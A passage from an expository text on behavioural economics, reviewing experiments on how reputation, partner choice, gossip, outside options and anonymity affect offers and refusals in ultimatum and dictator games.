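Not every experiment has found that responders refuse more when a refusal can bring later benefits. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, gave psychology students in Sydney four versions of the mini-ultimatum game. In each version, the proposer divided 10 units, worth 5 Australian dollars in total, and could offer 2 and keep 8. The alternative was to offer 5, 8 or 0 in three of the versions, and in the fourth it was also 2, so the proposer had no real choice.

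In their first experiment, 50 responders played each version once, anonymously. In the second, 45 responders believed a coin flip determined the offer, so they could not blame the proposer for it. The third had 192 participants in groups of two proposers and two responders. Each responder played two rounds with one proposer and then two with the other, with a different version each round. Before the players switched partners, the experimenters announced everyone's decisions to the whole group. The players did not know how many rounds there would be or when they would switch.

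The table shows how many responders refused the offer of 2.

| What else the proposer could have offered | Played once | Played once, coin flip decides | Repeated, with public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 37% | 52% |
| 8 | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| 0 | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Nothing different | 14% | 22% | 49% |

Responders clearly care about the proposer's intentions. A responder is far more likely to refuse the same offer of 2 if the proposer passed over an equal split than if his only alternative was to give her nothing. When a coin toss determines the offer, refusals in the equal-split version drop from 60% to 37%.

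Güney and Newell expected repetition and a public record to increase refusals in the equal-split version, because responders would want to look tough. They also expected fewer refusals when the alternative was 0, because responders would want to reward a proposer who had chosen the kinder option. Neither happened, and the only clear change was in the version without a choice, where refusals rose from 14% to 49%. They conclude that reputation and future dealings matter only when fairness considerations are weak, particularly when the responder cannot attribute bad intentions to the proposer.

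The refusals in the no-choice version look like signals. In the first round with a new partner, 74% of responders refused, and in the second round with the same partner, 42% did. After the switch, the rates were 62% and then 17%. Each percentage comes from only 24 responders, but the drop is statistically significant both times. The proposer had done nothing that deserved punishment, but by refusing at the start, a responder could warn him what to offer when he did have a choice.

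The lack of an effect in the equal-split version is less informative than it seems. A responder who raises her threshold from 3 to 4, as the average responder did in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, refuses an offer of 2 both before and after. The mini-game detects a change in threshold only if it crosses 2 (or 5). An effect could still have appeared, since 40% of the responders who played once accepted the offer of 2. But given the sample sizes, the fall in the rejection rate from 60% to 52% is compatible with anything from a true fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 9.

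The responders in Sydney also had less to gain from refusing, because they played only two rounds with each partner and the proposer's options changed every time. Tham and co-authors used the same choice between an equal split and an 80–20 split but kept it fixed for ten rounds with one partner, and the prospect of better offers did increase refusals. The length of the relationship is a likely reason for the difference, although the experiments also differ in their participants, stakes and instructions. Together they suggest that people who already refuse an offer because it is unfair have little room to refuse it more often, but they do not establish that fairness overrides reputation in general.

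### What can a refusal achieve among strangers?

A refusal can influence later offers even if nobody keeps a record of who refused. Fehr and Fischbacher ran a further experiment in which ten proposers each met a different responder in each of ten rounds. After a refusal, proposers raised their next offer by 7% of the sum. A responder who refuses 3 out of 10 therefore gives up 3, while the proposer's next responder is offered about 0.7 more.

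Azar, Lahav and Voslinsky (2015), in *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game*, found a similar reaction among 68 Israeli students. They played five rounds with randomly changing partners, dividing 50 shekels (about 14 dollars) in each, and were paid for one round that the computer picked at the end. Offers rose after a refusal, but proposers' stated beliefs about the lowest acceptable offer did not, which makes it doubtful that they had learned anything specific about responders. They may have become more cautious, or they may have returned to their usual offers, since unusually low offers are the most likely to be refused.

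The students' beliefs also suggest that responders have a collective reputation for toughness. Proposers estimated the lowest offer responders would accept at 20% of the sum or less in only 24 of 170 cases, while responders gave an estimate that low for other responders in 58 of 170. Proposers expected more resistance than responders expected from one another, which may have supported high offers even without a record of each responder's past decisions.

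A shared reputation of this kind has more time to form in a longer series. Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013), in *Learning (not) to yield*, had 128 students in Jena play 100 rounds in groups of four proposers and four responders. The computer formed new pairs at random every round, so a proposer met each responder in the group about 25 times but could not tell which one he was facing. After each round, both players learned the offer and the threshold. The sum to be divided was 10 points, at 25 points to the euro, and participants earned about 22 euros on average, including a small show-up fee.

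Offers averaged 4.97 and thresholds 4.79. At first, about 60% of choices were for an equal split, and this share grew over the first half of the session. After each round, half the groups also saw the median offer and threshold in the other three pairs, but this did not significantly change the averages.

The thresholds are higher than those in Fehr and Fischbacher's reputation condition, even though no proposer could look up an individual's past. One reason is that when nearly everyone offers 5, a responder who demands 5 seldom has to give up any money. An average of 4.79 therefore does not mean that she would have refused 4 if it had been offered regularly. The players also had more experience, since all of them had taken part in at least one earlier ultimatum experiment.

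Reputation seems to have played some part too. A responder who reveals a low threshold teaches one of only four proposers that responders will accept less, and she is likely to meet him again soon. Her incentive to be tough is weaker than it would be with an individual record, because the other three responders share the benefit while she bears the whole cost. But equal sharing declined sharply in the last few rounds, and the change came mainly from responders, who lowered their demands, though few proposers took advantage of this.

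The decline is good evidence that responders had been holding out for more than the least they would accept, because a dislike of unequal shares should be as strong in the hundredth round as in the fiftieth. The timing also fits Kreps and Wilson's model, in which fair offers last until a few rounds before the end.

### What if the same two people keep bargaining?

Few researchers have studied ultimatum games between fixed partners. In *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, Slembeck (1999) had participants play the same opponent repeatedly and found more competitive behaviour, on average, than in the usual design with new partners each round. Pairs also disagreed more often. He found a significant number of "tough" players as well as the "fair" ones seen in earlier experiments. He argues that the fairness observed in the laboratory depends partly on rematching players each round, which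 prevents reputations from forming.

This is compatible with Fehr and Fischbacher's finding that reputation raises offers, because the two settings differ in who can gain from a reputation. In their experiment, only the responder has a record. A proposer who holds out against a tough responder loses money and gains nothing later, because the next responder won't know he did, so he does best to give her what she demands. With fixed partners, both players have a reason to hold out, as in Kreps and Wilson's model of a single competitor who can enter repeatedly.

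Avrahami and colleagues explain Slembeck's high rate of disagreement in much the same way. They thought a milder version of this contest might develop in their own groups, but offers and thresholds settled close to half. Random pairing probably contributed to this. If a proposer refuses to raise his offers and a responder starts accepting less as a result, three other proposers may benefit as much as he does, so he has less reason to hold out than he would with a fixed partner.

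A reputation for toughness makes offers fairer when only responders can build one. When proposers can too, reputation-building may lead to more rejections rather than better offers. Many ordinary relationships, such as that between a landlord and a long-standing tenant, resemble Slembeck's design more than Fehr and Fischbacher's.

### What if proposers can look up the threshold itself?

A responder's past refusals are only a rough guide to what she will accept today. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2006) let proposers learn the responder's current minimum for free before making an offer. The responder set her minimum without knowing whether the proposer would look.

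In theory, being able to see a responder's past decisions should work against the proposer. If the responder expects him to check her record and offer the least she will accept, she can demand nearly the whole sum, as in Nowak and colleagues' simulations with full information and no ceiling on demands.

The actual proposers did not let this happen. As the experiment went on, more of them looked at the responder's minimum and more used it to maximize their earnings, but a substantial proportion chose to remain uninformed. Most of those who looked matched the minimum only if it was half or less. An earlier version of the paper (Poulsen and Tan, 2004) reports that the option to look lowered proposers' earnings and raised responders', though by less than the theory predicts. It also led to more waste.

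This resistance protects the equal split. Suppose the sum is 10, a share s of proposers look and then meet any demand, and the rest offer at most 5. A responder who demands 5 gets 5 if the rest offer that much. If she demands a larger amount x, she gets x from the first group and nothing from the rest, or s × x on average. When s is below one-half, that average is less than 5 even if she demands nearly everything. In Poulsen and Tan's experiment, s was below one-half because most of the proposers who looked refused to offer more than half.

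Nowak and colleagues had to assume a ceiling at half, but here the participants imposed one themselves, even when it lost them money. A proposer who knows that the responder will accept nothing below 7 can earn 3 by offering 7, but earns nothing if he offers 5. He is turning down a bad deal at his own expense, much as responders do in a single game, and a concern for money explains neither choice. Generosity alone doesn't explain his choice either, because many of the same proposers offered less than half when the responder's minimum allowed it. Poulsen and Tan describe this as a self-serving kind of fairness.

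Evolutionary models usually assume that people seek information only when it is worth the cost. In the model of *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, responders get a larger share when information about their thresholds is cheaper and more reliable. Each proposer would like to have this information, but in the long run it hurts proposers as a group. Experiments suggest that people seek both less and more information than these models assume. Some of Poulsen and Tan's proposers declined free information. In *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, Gehrig, Güth and Levinsky (2003) studied bargainers who could find out what the players would receive if they failed to agree. These bargainers acquired far more information than was worthwhile.

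Such behaviour could change the prediction of Berger and De Silva's model, in which fair offers break down once proposers stop paying to check responders' records. If some proposers keep checking even when they no longer gain from it, soft responders will still get worse offers than tough ones and be less likely to spread unnoticed. However, Gehrig and colleagues studied information about the players' alternatives, and people may be less curious about a stranger's past refusals.

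## What does a proposer gain from being known as fair?

A proposer known for fairness gets more partners, or better ones, while a responder known for toughness gets better offers. People have a more obvious reason to ask about a proposer's past offers than about a responder's past refusals, because they may be able to deal with a different proposer.

Suppose a proposer who always offers 5 out of 10 can find a partner whenever he wants one. If he offers 2 instead, he keeps 8 from each deal, but some people hear about it and go elsewhere. He earns nothing from people who avoid him, just as he earns nothing from people who refuse his offer, so the break-even point is again three in eight. If more than three in eight people avoid him, he does better by being fair, even if he cares only about money.

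A responder can also lose much less by avoiding a stingy proposer than by refusing his offer in the ultimatum game. *Why humans might help strangers* makes a similar point about rewards: people can reward someone for past help by choosing him as a partner in a joint project, and they need not give anything up to do so, because the project benefits both sides. Likewise, a responder who leaves a stingy proposer for a fairer one punishes the first and loses only the time it takes to find the second. According to *Biological trade and markets*, a review of exchange among animals and people, desertion controls a partner's behaviour in much the same way as retaliation within the relationship. The threat to leave is believable because the responder gains by carrying it out.

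### What could the responder get elsewhere?

In economics, a player's "outside option" is what they can expect after walking away from a bargain. Many models assume a value for it. In 2011, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard instead derived it from the other bargains available in the population. *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, by Debove, Baumard and André, explains and extends this approach.

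In the 2011 model, people meet at random and chance decides who proposes. If the responder refuses, both look for someone else. Searching reduces the value of the next bargain to a fraction d of what it would be worth now. The two shares add up to 10 and everyone is equally likely to play either role, so a bargain is worth 5 on average, whatever offers are customary. A responder should therefore refuse anything below 5d, and a proposer has no reason to offer more than that. If d is 0.9, he offers 4.5. As d approaches 1, his offer approaches 5.

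Offers rise to this level even if they start very low. Suppose everyone offers 1 and accepts anything. A responder who refuses an offer of 1 is equally likely to be the proposer next time and keep 9, or to be offered 1 again. Refusing therefore yields 5 on average, or 4.5 after the cost of searching, which is more than the 1 from accepting. Responders who refuse become more common, and proposers have to offer more to get a deal.

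Nowak and colleagues had to cap responders' demands to keep offers from rising past half, a restriction that Debove and colleagues call arbitrary. Here the proposer's own alternatives limit those demands. If a responder insists on 7, the proposer can keep only 3 by agreeing but can expect 4.5 by looking for someone else.

The equal split depends on people changing roles. Suppose that tenants are always responders and landlords always proposers. If every landlord offers 5, a tenant who refuses can expect only 4.5 after another search, so she will accept an offer of 4.5. Once all landlords offer 4.5, an offer of 4.05 is enough, and so on towards zero. Being free to refuse helps a tenant little if every other landlord would treat her the same way. Reputation could stop this decline, because tenants who know the landlords' records can go straight to one who offers more.

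### What if some people are always stronger?

Debove and colleagues consider a population of strong and weak individuals in which the stronger of two is more likely to propose. In the extreme case, a strong player always proposes to a weak one, and chance decides only between equals. Let x be the share of weak players and v what a weak player earns from an average bargain. With probability x she meets another weak player and gets 5 on average. Otherwise she meets a strong one, who offers just enough to stop her leaving, which is dv. So

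v = 5x + (1 − x)dv

and the strong player's offer works out at 5xd/(1 − (1 − x)d). The table compares this with the offer when chance always decides who proposes.

| Value of waiting (d) | Chance decides who proposes | Strong to weak, half the population weak | Strong to weak, one in twenty weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Strength hardly matters when players lose almost nothing by waiting. A weak player can then turn down strong proposers until she meets another weak player, so her best alternative matters more than her average one. If she loses a lot by waiting, holding out isn't worth it, especially when there are few other weak players.

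Simulations of many generations give similar results. If people find new partners quickly compared with how long deals last, strong players evolve to offer weak ones close to half, even when only 5% of the population is weak. Nearly equal shares also evolve in populations of just 50. If finding a partner takes a long time, offers to weak players stay very low.

The argument fails if strong players can stop weak ones from dealing with each other, or can force them into a deal. Debove and colleagues think this is usually too much work, because the strong would have to spend their time guarding others instead of producing anything. Their reasoning is less convincing for societies with police, property law or slavery, and they speculate that weak partner choice might help explain slavery and monopoly.

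### When are unequal shares fair?

In a standard ultimatum game, the experimenter provides the money, so neither player has contributed more than the other. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) applies the same reasoning to people who produce what they divide. Some produce 1 unit in a partnership and others produce 2, so a mixed pair makes 3. The high producer won't accept less than 2, because she could average that with another high producer. The low producer won't accept less than 1, because she could average that with another low producer. Those shares add up to 3, so the high producer gets two-thirds.

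The 500 simulated individuals started out giving nothing and accepting any offer. When changing partners was easy, low producers ended up giving high producers 66% of what they made together, and equal producers split equally. Shares also became proportional to contributions when productivity varied continuously, and when individuals put in different amounts of time. When changing partners was hard, whoever decided the split kept most of what the two had made, even if he had produced less than half of it.

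The result is neat partly because a mixed pair makes exactly the sum of its members' contributions. If working well together let them make 4, they would have an extra unit to divide, and what each could get with a partner of the same type would not determine who gets it.

In auction experiments by Güth and Tietz, the proposer's role cost about twice as much as the responder's, and the responder's share was around a third. Proportional shares may explain this result, since the model predicts that split if players treat the price of a role as a contribution. But the expected split could instead have determined the prices, because bidders would also pay twice as much for a role that they expected to earn them twice as much.

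Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue in *A mutualistic approach to morality* that people who offer too little are left out of cooperation, while people who offer too much are exploited. In their model, the best offer gives a partner exactly what she could get elsewhere.

DeScioli (2013) objects that this theory implies that supply and demand should determine what people consider fair, yet people often think that prices in competitive markets are unfair. If hundreds of workers compete for a few jobs, each worker has poor alternatives, so the theory implies that a very low wage is fair, but many people would disagree.

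In their 2017 paper, Debove and colleagues suggest that the bargaining took place over the course of evolution and left people with a genuine sense of fairness, which they apply without working out what anyone could earn elsewhere. A modern wage can therefore seem unfair even if it matches the worker's alternatives. This could answer the objection, but it makes the theory harder to test, because evidence about people's present alternatives no longer counts clearly for or against it.

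In laboratory bargaining, players demand more when experimenters increase what they will receive if the bargain fails, and equal splits become less common when the two players' alternatives differ. Experiments in which players choose their partners have also produced equal shares, but only between people with equally good alternatives. Both results fit the model better than they fit a fixed preference for equal splits.

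### Can a responder be too tough?

In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) object that Nowak and colleagues' model leaves out proposers' ability to avoid demanding responders, as responders might avoid stingy proposers. Responders known for high thresholds may lose the chance to play at all, because proposers would prefer someone easier to satisfy. Nowak and colleagues' model pairs players at random, as does Ichinose and Sayama's own.

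A responder who demands 5 instead of 3 can lose up to two-fifths of her bargains before she is worse off. Whether she loses more than that depends on how many other responders would take less and how easily proposers can find them. The experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher could not measure this loss, because every responder met a proposer in every game, whatever her record. If proposers could have chosen their responders, responders might well have raised their minimum demands less.

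Chang, Levinboim and Maheswaran built such a market in *The Social Ultimatum Game*, using only simulated players. In each round, every agent chooses another agent and offers a share of 10, so an agent can receive several offers or none. Proposers usually approach whoever seems to have the lowest threshold and offer that amount, but occasionally they try a slightly lower offer on someone chosen at random. Responders' thresholds move towards the offers they receive, so an agent who gets only low offers gradually learns to accept them.

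All agents start by offering and demanding 5, so at first many partners look equally good. In one version, a proposer picks among them at random, and in another, it favours those who have recently made it offers. With six agents, the second rule produced three stable pairs, and thresholds stayed close to 5. With five agents, two pairs formed and the fifth agent was left over. It kept making offers to the others but received few in return, most of them low, and its threshold fell. When proposers chose at random, several agents were neglected at times, and their thresholds fell too.

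Fair offers in this market survive more through loyalty between partners than through toughness. Agents who make offers get offers back, so a proposer can gain from his record. But the arrangement is fragile. Adding a single agent that starts with very low offers and then keeps trying to undercut the others makes it considerably more likely that an agent will come to accept 4. Fast learning and frequent searches for a better deal also weaken the arrangement. Chang and colleagues chose the agents' rules, so the simulations show what loyalty could do but not whether people behave this way.

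### Do people choose fair partners?

In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay, 2007), two players could each donate up to 10 dollars in a joint game, and a third player then played with one of them. In some conditions chance decided which one, and in another the third player chose. People donated more when their generosity could help them get chosen. The title of *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* reports similar competition among chimpanzees. But such competition can go beyond an equal share, so it explains generosity more directly than it explains fairness.

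*Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016) used a modified dictator game to study how people choose partners. Receivers saw how two dictators had treated others in a first game, then picked one of them for a second (The Conversation's *Does it really pay to be generous?* also describes this procedure). When the dictators had been equally fair or equally unfair, receivers usually preferred the richer one. Between a rich, stingy dictator and a poor, fair one, they tended to choose the fair one. This preference was stronger when a dictator's present wealth did not predict his wealth in the next game.

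A receiver who only wants money might choose in the same way, because she receives the dictator's wealth multiplied by the share he gives away. A dictator who has 10 and gives half provides 5, while one who has 20 and gives a fifth provides only 4. But if the stingy dictator has 50, he provides 10 and becomes the better partner. In a later study by Yuta Kawamura and Pat Barclay, people's choices partly followed this pattern. As PsyPost's *People prefer generous partners over wealthy ones unless wealth is highly unequal* reports, people chose by wealth or generosity, whichever varied more between potential partners.

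A reputation for fairness is therefore worth most to a proposer whose rivals have about as much to offer as he does. A much richer rival can be stingy and still attract partners. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) gave 336 people different amounts of money and different levels of productivity, then had them contribute repeatedly to shared projects in groups of eight. They found that choosing partners can increase inequality. This is consistent with the 2017 model, which ties people's shares to what they contribute, but it counts against the idea that partner choice generally makes people more equal.

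### What happens when the responder can gossip?

A proposer's reputation can also reach people who never saw what he did. In 2008, Jared Piazza and Jesse Bering reported that the threat of gossip made people more generous in a dictator game. In *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2019), Wu, Balliet and colleagues tested the effect of gossip in both games with 240 students at a Dutch university, in groups of three.

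The first player divided 100 units with the second, in either a dictator game or an ultimatum game. The first player then played a trust game with the third, who had 100 units and could send the first any part of them. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the first player could return any amount. In half the groups, the third player saw the second player's ratings of how trustworthy, friendly, considerate and generous the first had been before the trust game began, and the first player knew from the start that this would happen. The third player never saw the offer itself.

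| First game | Gossip? | Average offer | Sent by the third player | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | No | 41 | 62 | 33% |
| Dictator | Yes | 48 | 74 | 39% |
| Ultimatum | No | 45 | 79 | 33% |
| Ultimatum | Yes | 59 | 58 | 23% |

Across both games, the possibility of gossip raised the average offer from 43 to 53, a statistically significant difference. The increase was larger in the ultimatum game, but with only 20 proposers in each condition, the difference between the games could easily be due to chance. So could the average offer above half. The researchers also did not assign participants to the four conditions at random, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

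Third players did not send noticeably more to first players with better ratings. The correlation was 0.05, although with 40 pairs the true figure could be as high as about 0.35. A small increase in what third players sent would have made generosity profitable. Each extra unit they sent was tripled, and first players returned just under a third of the result, so they gained about 2 units. A first player who gave away 10 more units in the first game therefore needed only about 5 more from the third player to come out ahead.

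Proposers therefore seem to have cared about a reputation that did them little good. They may have expected third players to pay more attention to the ratings, or they may simply have wanted a stranger to think well of them. Even dictators whom nobody could gossip about gave 41%, compared with the usual 28% or so that Wu and colleagues cite. Wu and colleagues suggest that merely expecting to deal with another person afterwards may have changed how people behaved. If so, calculation about reputation cannot be the whole explanation, because these dictators' next partner would hear nothing about what they gave.

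The ratings were also less informative in the ultimatum game, where their correlation with the offer was 0.42, compared with 0.66 in the dictator game. A fair offer is poor proof of fairness when the responder can refuse, because the proposer may just be afraid of a refusal, whereas a dictator who gives half probably wants to. Wu and colleagues speculate that third players distrusted ultimatum proposers who knew that others would rate them, because such proposers had two selfish reasons to be generous. In the groups with gossip, third players sent 74 units to former dictators and 58 to former ultimatum proposers. Their wariness was justified, since the former proposers also returned a much smaller share.

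Most of the evidence that people give more to protect their reputation, or choose partners for their fairness, comes from dictator games and shared projects. These experiments can show that reputation matters, but not how much it adds to an ordinary ultimatum offer. Suppose a proposer would give 2 out of 10 if neither refusal nor reputation were at stake, and either concern alone would raise this to 4. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, the prospect of gossip raises his gift from 2 to 4. In the ultimatum game he offers 4 with or without gossip, because the offer that prevents a refusal also protects his reputation.

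## Do fair offers survive when nobody can identify the proposer?

A proposer who expects gossip may make a fair offer to get better treatment from the next person he deals with. He may also want to look fair to people who can do nothing for him, such as the experimenter. In most bargaining experiments, the players don't learn each other's names, but the experimenters know who offered what because they have to pay everyone the right amount. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suggest that participants may worry about seeming greedy to the experimenters. Participants may also fear that a greedy choice will cost them an invitation to later experiments, which is a concern about income rather than social image. A double-blind design removes both concerns by preventing the experimenters from knowing who made each offer.

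### How can a choice stay secret?

In a dictator game procedure that Hoffman and colleagues developed, fifteen people sit in room A and fourteen in room B, and each gets 5 dollars for turning up. One person in room A earns another 10 dollars as monitor and hands a plain envelope to each of the other fourteen people in that room. Twelve of the envelopes each contain ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. The other two each contain only twenty blank slips.

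Each dictator opens the envelope inside a large cardboard box at the back of the room. He pockets ten pieces of paper, in any mixture of bills and blank slips, and leaves ten in the envelope for a stranger in room B. Then he seals the envelope, drops it into a common box and leaves. Every sealed envelope holds ten pieces of paper, so its thickness doesn't reveal how much money is inside. The monitor carries the box to room B, hands out the envelopes and records their contents without names.

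The two envelopes without money also shield the dictators from the recipients' judgment, because a recipient who finds ten blank slips cannot be sure that anybody kept money from her. The experimenters learn how many people gave each amount, which is all they need, but not who gave what.

Secrecy is harder to arrange in the ultimatum game, because each proposer's payment depends on how a particular responder replied.

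### What should happen when the audience disappears?

If proposers are generous because they want to look fair, they should offer less when nobody can identify them. How much less depends on whether the responder can refuse. The table gives a proposer's average payoff from dividing 10 units, using the hypothetical acceptance rates from earlier (100% for an offer of 5, 90% for 4 and 30% for 2). In this example, responders never accept 0, and an identifiable proposer loses 1.2 in social image for each unit his offer falls below 5.

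| Offer | Ultimatum, identified | Ultimatum, secret | Dictator, identified | Dictator, secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 0 | −6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

This man offers 5 in both games when somebody can identify him. In secret, he offers 4 in the ultimatum game and 0 in the dictator game. As with gossip, fear of refusal can hide how much he cares about his image, so a small effect of secrecy on ultimatum offers doesn't show that proposers are indifferent to what others think.

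Secrecy could have a larger effect if responders also care what observers think of them. A responder may refuse an offer of 2 because she doesn't want the experimenters to think she is a pushover. She would then accept it if her choice were secret, and proposers who expected this, or learned it from experience, could safely offer less. The claim that social image explains fair ultimatum offers is therefore strongest if social image also explains refusals.

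### Taking away the audience or taking away the punishment

Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested this claim in an experiment published in 1995. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the design. Proposers had $4 to divide and could choose only between an equal split and one that favoured themselves. The unequal split left the responder $1.80 in the first round, then $1.40, $1.00, $0.60 and $0.20. Rounds six to ten repeated this sequence. Each condition had ten proposers and ten responders, and nobody was paired with the same person twice. Participants kept their earnings from all ten rounds.

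In one condition, players played this simplified ultimatum game in the usual way, and the experimenters could see who did what. In the second, they played the same game without the experimenters knowing who did what. In the third, the experimenters could again see who did what, but the players played an impunity game, in which a responder who refused the unequal split lost her own share but left the proposer's untouched.

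If people make fair offers to impress the experimenters, the impunity game should look like the ordinary ultimatum game, because the experimenters are watching in both. If people make fair offers because responders punish unfair ones, the secret game should look like the ordinary game instead. Bolton and Zwick counted how often play followed the subgame-perfect prediction, with the proposer choosing the unequal split and the responder accepting it. These are the figures for the last five rounds:

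| Condition | Can experimenters identify players? | Can responders punish? | Play as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ultimatum game | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| Secret ultimatum game | No | Yes | 46% |
| Impunity game | Yes | No | 100% |

With ten pairs playing five rounds, the percentages correspond to 15, 23 and 50 games out of 50. The eight-game difference between the ordinary and secret conditions is small enough to be due to chance, even if we treat all 50 games as independent. They weren't, because the same 20 people played them. Secrecy may have had a moderate effect or none. Removing the punishment clearly had an effect, since proposers in the impunity game took the larger share every time, even though they knew the experimenters were watching.

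Most of the ultimatum games still departed from the prediction when played in secret, which counts against the stronger version of the social-image account. If both the offers and the refusals had been meant to impress the experimenters, secrecy should have eliminated nearly all of these departures.

However, the 100% probably exaggerates how selfish the proposers were, because they had only two options. When Bolton and colleagues later let dictators give any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $5 out of $10, about 56% gave nothing, compared with 93% when the only choices were $5 and nothing. People who would have given a dollar or two evidently preferred giving nothing to giving $5, a pattern the researchers call "I'm no saint". Some proposers in the impunity game may also have been willing to give a small amount but had no option to do so.

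### How much do dictators give in secret?

Secrecy seemed to matter far more in the dictator game. With the envelope procedure, about two-thirds of Hoffman and colleagues' 36 dictators gave nothing, and 84% gave at most $1 of their $10. Two gave half, and one gave $9. When Forsythe and colleagues ran a $10 dictator game in which the experimenters could identify the players, 79% of dictators gave something and 20% gave half.

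Hoffman and colleagues conclude that an apparent taste for fairness, in both ultimatum and dictator games, is mostly a concern about what others know. Their envelope experiment does not justify the claim about ultimatum games. The hypothetical proposer in the table above gives nothing as a secret dictator but still offers 4 when a responder can refuse, and his ultimatum offer depends little on who is watching.

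Even for dictators, the evidence is less clear than it first appears. The envelopes changed more than secrecy. Forsythe and colleagues had told each pair that a sum was "provisionally allocated" to both of them, which may suggest that the recipient has some claim to it. A dictator alone with an envelope of cash gets no such hint. The average gifts in several 10-dollar games, which Bolton and colleagues put together, show how much the wording and the assignment of roles can matter:

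| Experiment | What the dictator did | Identifiable? | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues | Divided a sum allocated to the pair | Yes | $2.33 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Set a price as a seller chosen by chance | Yes | $2.67 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Set a price as a seller who had won a quiz | Yes | $1.25 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Filled envelopes, with a monitor and some empty envelopes | No | $0.92 |
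| Hoffman and colleagues | Filled envelopes, without these precautions | No | $1.05 |

Sellers who had won their role in a quiz on current events gave less than half as much as sellers chosen by chance, even though the experimenters could identify every seller. Ultimatum offers also fell when proposers were sellers who had earned the role. Fewer than 45% of them offered at least 4 dollars, compared with more than 85% of proposers when chance assigned the roles and the task was to divide 10 dollars.

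To isolate the effect of secrecy, experimenters have to use the same wording in the secret and identifiable versions of a game. Bolton and colleagues did this with a dictator game described to everyone as a game between player A and player B. In the secret version, dictators put the recipient's cash in small unmarked boxes and dropped these into a common bin. The researchers found no evidence that secrecy reduced giving. Identifiable dictators already gave little, but 44% gave something, so giving could have fallen further.

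Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, applied exactly the same change in secrecy to three of the most common games in this field and found no significant effect in any of them. The large drop in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment was therefore probably due largely to how the task looked to the participants. Participants may simply care little about what experimenters think of them, since experimenters are strangers who watch hundreds of people make the same choice.

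Dictators may not be giving to impress anonymous recipients either. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, points out that players in a standard experiment are anonymous but not private, because the recipient knows what the dictator did, though not who the dictator was. An experimenter can make the decision private by presenting the gift as a bonus for another task, so that the recipient never hears of a dictator game. Winking varied what recipients knew and found that it made little difference to what dictators gave.

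Other participants seem to matter more. At the University of Zurich, Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey had dictators and recipients stand up and look at each other for a few seconds. None of these dictators kept the whole sum, while a third of those in the standard game did. However, the players were students in the same course, so some may have shared because they expected to see each other again.

### Does it matter whose name the players know?

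Most everyday dealings fall between anonymity and a face-to-face meeting. In *What's in a Name?*, Charness and Gneezy (2000) reduced anonymity very slightly. Students in Tilburg divided 100 points, worth 25 guilders, with students in Amsterdam, and half of them learned the other person's surname. Each version of each game had 30 pairs.

In the dictator game, the surname raised the average gift from 18.3 points to 27.2. (The individual gifts listed in the paper average 30.5 rather than 27.2, which makes the effect larger.) The number of dictators who gave at least half rose from 6 to 13. In the ultimatum game, the average offer rose only from 43.2 to 45.3, and the difference was not statistically significant. Charness and Gneezy suggest that strategic thinking crowds out generosity when the other player can refuse.

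Another, simpler explanation is that half of the ultimatum proposers who were not told a name already offered 50, and proposers rarely offer more, so there was little room for a surname to raise offers. The data are also compatible with a true increase of six or seven points, which is not far below the effect in the dictator game.

Learning the recipient's surname does not make the dictator easier to identify. He may give more because she now seems like a real person, rather than because he cares more about her opinion of him. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to reveal each player's identity separately.

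In *Know your neighbor*, Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) varied whether players learned each other's names in 35 small villages in Sierra Leone, where players knew one another well. They formed 316 random pairs of household heads and gave each proposer 5,000 leones, about a day's wage. In some pairs, neither player learned who the other was. In others, only the proposer learned the responder's name, only the responder learned the proposer's, or both learned each other's.

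| Who learned the other's name? | Change in average offer (leones) |
|---|---|
| Neither | average offer 1,795 |
| Proposer only | +270 |
| Responder only | +4 |
| Both | +168 |

Proposers who knew the responder's name offered 15% more. When proposers knew in advance that the responder would learn their name, offers stayed almost the same. The margin of error is about 230 leones either way, so the true effect is unlikely to exceed 5% of the sum. When both players learned each other's names, the increase in offers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

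This result is surprisingly bad for both the social image and reputation explanations. A proposer has good reason to care how his offer looks when his neighbour knows exactly what he offered, since they will keep meeting in a village of about 220 people. Sircar and colleagues suggest that knowing the responder's name reduces the distance between the players, or that proposers adjust their offers to what that responder would consider fair. Neither explanation requires the responder to know who the proposer is.

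Two features of the setting may have hidden an effect of anonymity. In such a small place, proposers may have expected others to learn what they had offered, even when the researchers promised not to reveal their names. Fear of refusal may also have kept offers high in every condition, much as it does for the proposer in the first table. Responders refused only eight offers in the whole experiment, so proposers seem to have known what their neighbours would accept.

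### Why do so many people give exactly half?

In dictator games, typically 20 to 30% of people give exactly half. Few give slightly less, and hardly anyone gives more. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) argues that a simple preference for fairness does not easily explain this pattern.

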